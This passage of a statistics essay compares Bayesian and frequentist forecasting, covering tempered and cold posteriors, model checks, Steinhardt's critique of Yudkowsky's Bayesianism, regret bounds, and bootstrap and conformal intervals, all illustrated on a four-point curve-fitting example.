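Wu and Martin measured coverage for parameters, but forecasts of new readings need a further correction. In the example with an assumed σ of 0.1 and a true σ of 0.2, a power of ¼ doubles the width of the posterior for the mean, which makes its intervals exactly right. But each bell curve in the forecast still has a standard deviation of 0.1, so with many readings a 95 per cent interval for a new one has only about 67 per cent coverage. McLatchie and colleagues make this point generally and mention a remedy by Wu and Martin, which applies the power to the bell curves in the forecast as well. In this example, estimating σ from the data would be simpler.

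### Why sharper posteriors sometimes help neural networks

Researchers have often found the opposite of Grünwald and van Ommen's result in Bayesian neural networks, which put a probability distribution on the network's weights. Predictions improved when they raised the posterior to a power above one, which makes it narrower. They call this the cold posterior effect.

Some researchers blamed the effect on data augmentation, the practice of training on altered copies of the same images. But Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues (2021), in *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect*, found that it persisted when they modelled the copies properly. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) describes the effect as not fully explained. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024) concludes that it has several causes, which all seem to make the ordinary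 posterior fit the training data too loosely or overestimate the noise in them. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) also argues that the effect implies underfitting, together with a wrong prior or likelihood.

The latest evidence points to the approximations. Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, tested seven approximation methods with four simple priors on three sets of images. The choice of prior hardly mattered. The cold posterior effect was strong for methods that treat the uncertainty in each weight as independent and much weaker for methods that average several trained networks. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026) gives a likely reason. Ignoring the correlations between weights can make predictions too uncertain, and sharpening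 the posterior partly compensates. In the example of the line through two readings, ignoring the covariance between intercept and slope likewise made the height at x = −4 look too uncertain. Cheng and colleagues did not test more elaborate priors, so the prior may still be part of the explanation.

### Four checks and what they miss

A good fit to the data is weak evidence for a model, because a posterior, like any fit, is adapted to the data used to compute it and will usually predict new data less well. Akaike's correction for this optimism was one nat for the plug-in prediction on the four data points. For the posterior prediction, with a flat prior and known σ, the optimism is 0.67 nats. Averaging over the posterior therefore reduces the optimism without removing it, and the two figures are almost the same when there are many data points.

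A sensible first step is a posterior predictive check. The analyst draws parameters from the posterior, simulates a full data set from them, repeats this many times, and sees whether the real data look unusual among the simulated ones. The result depends on which feature of the data the analyst compares. For the straight line, comparing the average height would reveal nothing, because a fitted line always reproduces it. Comparing the middle readings with those at the ends would reveal the bend if there were enough data. At the usual 5 per cent level, the best test for this bend detects it 63 per cent of the time with ten readings, but only 24 per cent of the time with four. A posterior predictive check may do worse, because the simulated data come from a posterior already fitted to the real data.

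The next step is to score predictions of held-out points, usually with the same leave-one-out log score that stacking uses. This ensures that a model is not tested on a reading used to fit it, but it tests predictions only at positions where there are data. On the four dots, the posterior prediction beats the plug-in by an average of 0.3 nats in total, and chance variation is large enough that the plug-in scores better in about 60 per cent of data sets. At x = 2, where the forecast is needed, the posterior prediction's average advantage is about 485 nats. An analyst who cares about squared error should score that as well, because Grünwald and van Ommen's experiment shows that a forecast can have an excellent log score and a badly misplaced centre.

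The analyst can then check coverage by drawing parameters from the prior, simulating data, and counting how often the 95 per cent intervals contain the true value. This is a good test of the computation, but it can't reveal a bad prior or a wrong model, because the simulated data come from that same prior and model. Real outcomes are a better test if there are enough of them. With only ten outcomes, intervals with a true coverage of 95 per cent will contain at least nine of them 91 per cent of the time, but intervals with a true coverage of 80 per cent will still do so 38 per cent of the time. A forecast can also have good coverage without being informative. For the parabola, a forecast from the experimenters' prior alone has perfect coverage even though it ignores the dots.

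A sensitivity analysis should vary the noise model as well as the prior, since the choice of σ alone could make an upward parabola look nearly certain or only slightly more likely than not. The analysis covers only the alternatives that someone thinks to try. For example, an analyst who fitted the straight line with several priors for the slope, and with both Gaussian and Student t errors, could get a forecast near 1.8 every time and wrongly conclude that it was reliable.

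Some errors pass all four checks undetected. For example, the curve y = 0.3|x| matches the parabola y = x² at the outer dots and is only 0.02 higher at the inner ones, which is less than the standard deviation of the noise even at the experimenters' lowest noise level. At x = 2, however, the curve's height is 0.6 and the parabola's is 4. Only information other than the four dots can rule out this curve.

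### The case against Bayes as the default

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has defended the view that Bayesian methods are the ideal and that other methods are good only to the extent that they approximate them. Jacob Steinhardt's *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics* and the 2025 post *Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian* argue against this view. The arguments they criticize include two well-known mathematical ones.

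According to the Dutch book argument, people whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability can be led to accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Steinhardt replies that he would rather have beliefs that match reality than beliefs that are merely consistent with each other. He compares the argument to stopping a trader whose program is about to make thousands of dollars and demanding a check that no subset of its trades could lose money. *Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian* adds that the argument requires exact coherence, which hardly anyone achieves, so it does not show that being approximately Bayesian is better than using another good method.

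The complete class theorem states that, under certain conditions, for every decision rule there is a Bayesian rule that does at least as well in every possible world. Steinhardt objects that the theorem doesn't identify that Bayesian rule, and that a rule nothing dominates can still be terrible, as with the Gaussian forecasts earlier. *Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian* calls the theorem the best argument on the Bayesian side, but points out that its proof does not require the prior to represent anyone's knowledge.

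Steinhardt prefers guarantees that hold in the worst case. Imagine betting on horse races with advice from K people, where each race costs between 0 and 1. Give every adviser the same weight at first, multiply each weight by exp(−τ × loss) after every race, and choose whom to follow at random in proportion to the weights. With a suitable τ, a standard result for the expected total loss is

your loss − the best adviser's loss ≤ √(½ T log K)

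after T races. This holds even if an opponent fixes the races to hurt you. With a billion advisers and 10,000 races, the difference is at most 322, or about 0.03 per race. But the guarantee is only relative to the best adviser, and it is empty when data are very sparse. After four races the bound is 6.4, although nobody can lose more than 4.

As Steinhardt notes, if the loss is the negative log score, the matching strategy is ordinary Bayesian updating. With equal prior weights on K advisers, the averaged forecast assigns the data at least 1/K of the probability that the best adviser assigned them. Its total log score is therefore at most log K worse than the best adviser's, however the data are generated. For a billion advisers, that is 20.7 nats. Bayesian averaging thus also has a worst-case guarantee, but only for the log score. In Grünwald and van Ommen's experiment, such a guarantee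 held, but the squared error was still terrible.

*Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian* puts two properties ahead of coherence. An ideal reasoner should approach the truth as data accumulate, and its stated probabilities should match how often things happen. In the post's example, a program estimates a physical constant from falling objects. If its 95 per cent intervals contained the true value only 1 per cent of the time, any engineer would suspect a bug, even if the intervals followed coherently from a prior. A subjective prior does not rule out such poor coverage in a finite sample.

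### Bootstrap and conformal intervals

The spread of bootstrap refits can give intervals of roughly the right width without a prior, even when the assumed noise is wrong, provided there are enough readings for the resamples to resemble new data. Four dots are far too few. They allow only 35 different resamples, ignoring order, and one draw in sixteen contains no outer dot. With the invented readings, those draws give a w between 6 and 9 and predict a height of 24 to 36 at x = 2. Resamples also cannot contain a bend or an outlier that was absent from the original readings.

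Conformal prediction guarantees coverage for finite samples. In its simplest form, the analyst fits any model to part of the data and measures the size of its errors on m other readings. For 95 per cent coverage, the interval for a new reading is the model's prediction plus or minus the k-th smallest of those errors, where k is 0.95(m + 1) rounded up. If the new reading comes from the same process as the m readings, its error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the interval contains the reading at least 95 per cent of the time, even if the model is completely wrong. A straight line fitted to the parabola between 0 and 1 would still give valid intervals for new readings from that range, only somewhat wider than those from the true curve.

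This method needs at least 19 readings set aside to give a finite 95 per cent interval, because k is larger than m when m is below 19. With four, the highest coverage a finite interval can guarantee is 80 per cent. The guarantee is also an average over the positions that the data come from, so intervals can be too narrow in some places and too wide in others. If the data come from between 0 and 1, there is no guarantee at all at x = 2, because errors in that range are no guide to errors so far outside it. *Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian* recommends conformal methods for calibration, which is good advice for forecasts within the range of plentiful data but does not solve the problem of the four dots.

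### The Bayesian replies

In the comments on Steinhardt's post, Yudkowsky says critics misunderstand what he is defending. He sees Bayesianism as an account of what makes reasoning correct, not a set of algorithms. He has no objection to using a frequentist method that works, but thinks there should be a Bayesian explanation of why it works. He still finds the Dutch book argument convincing, because a system that accepts a guaranteed loss must have some wrong answers even with unlimited computing power and a well-calibrated prior. He also doubts that guarantees based on past performance hold when circumstances change. Steinhardt replies that a prior doesn't solve that problem, since it only assigns the unwelcome possibilities a low probability.

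A commenter on the later post argues that Bayesian reasoning is useful in practice because it narrows the choice of estimators to a much smaller set that usually contains a good one. Frequentist theory allows any function of the data as an estimator, and its criteria for judging estimators can conflict. The commenter also responds to the post's argument that least squares is not exactly Bayesian under any proper prior, saying that a very wide prior gives practically the same answer. The commenter adds that a proper prior matches how analysts think, since anyone who got a slope of a trillion would assume they had made a mistake.

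This defence is strongest when data are sparse, because worst-case guarantees are then weak and outside knowledge helps most. It also depends on whether that knowledge is right. For the parabola at σ = 0.1, the experimenters' prior halved the average loss at x = 2 compared with a flat prior. But if w were 0, which their prior practically rules out, the loss under their prior would be about 46 nats, while the flat-prior loss would still be 3.4 nats.

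A Bayesian can guard against this by giving a tenth of the prior probability to a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation 1. Doing so adds about 0.1 nats to the loss when the experimenters' recipe is right, but if w is 0, it cuts the loss from about 46 nats to about 5.
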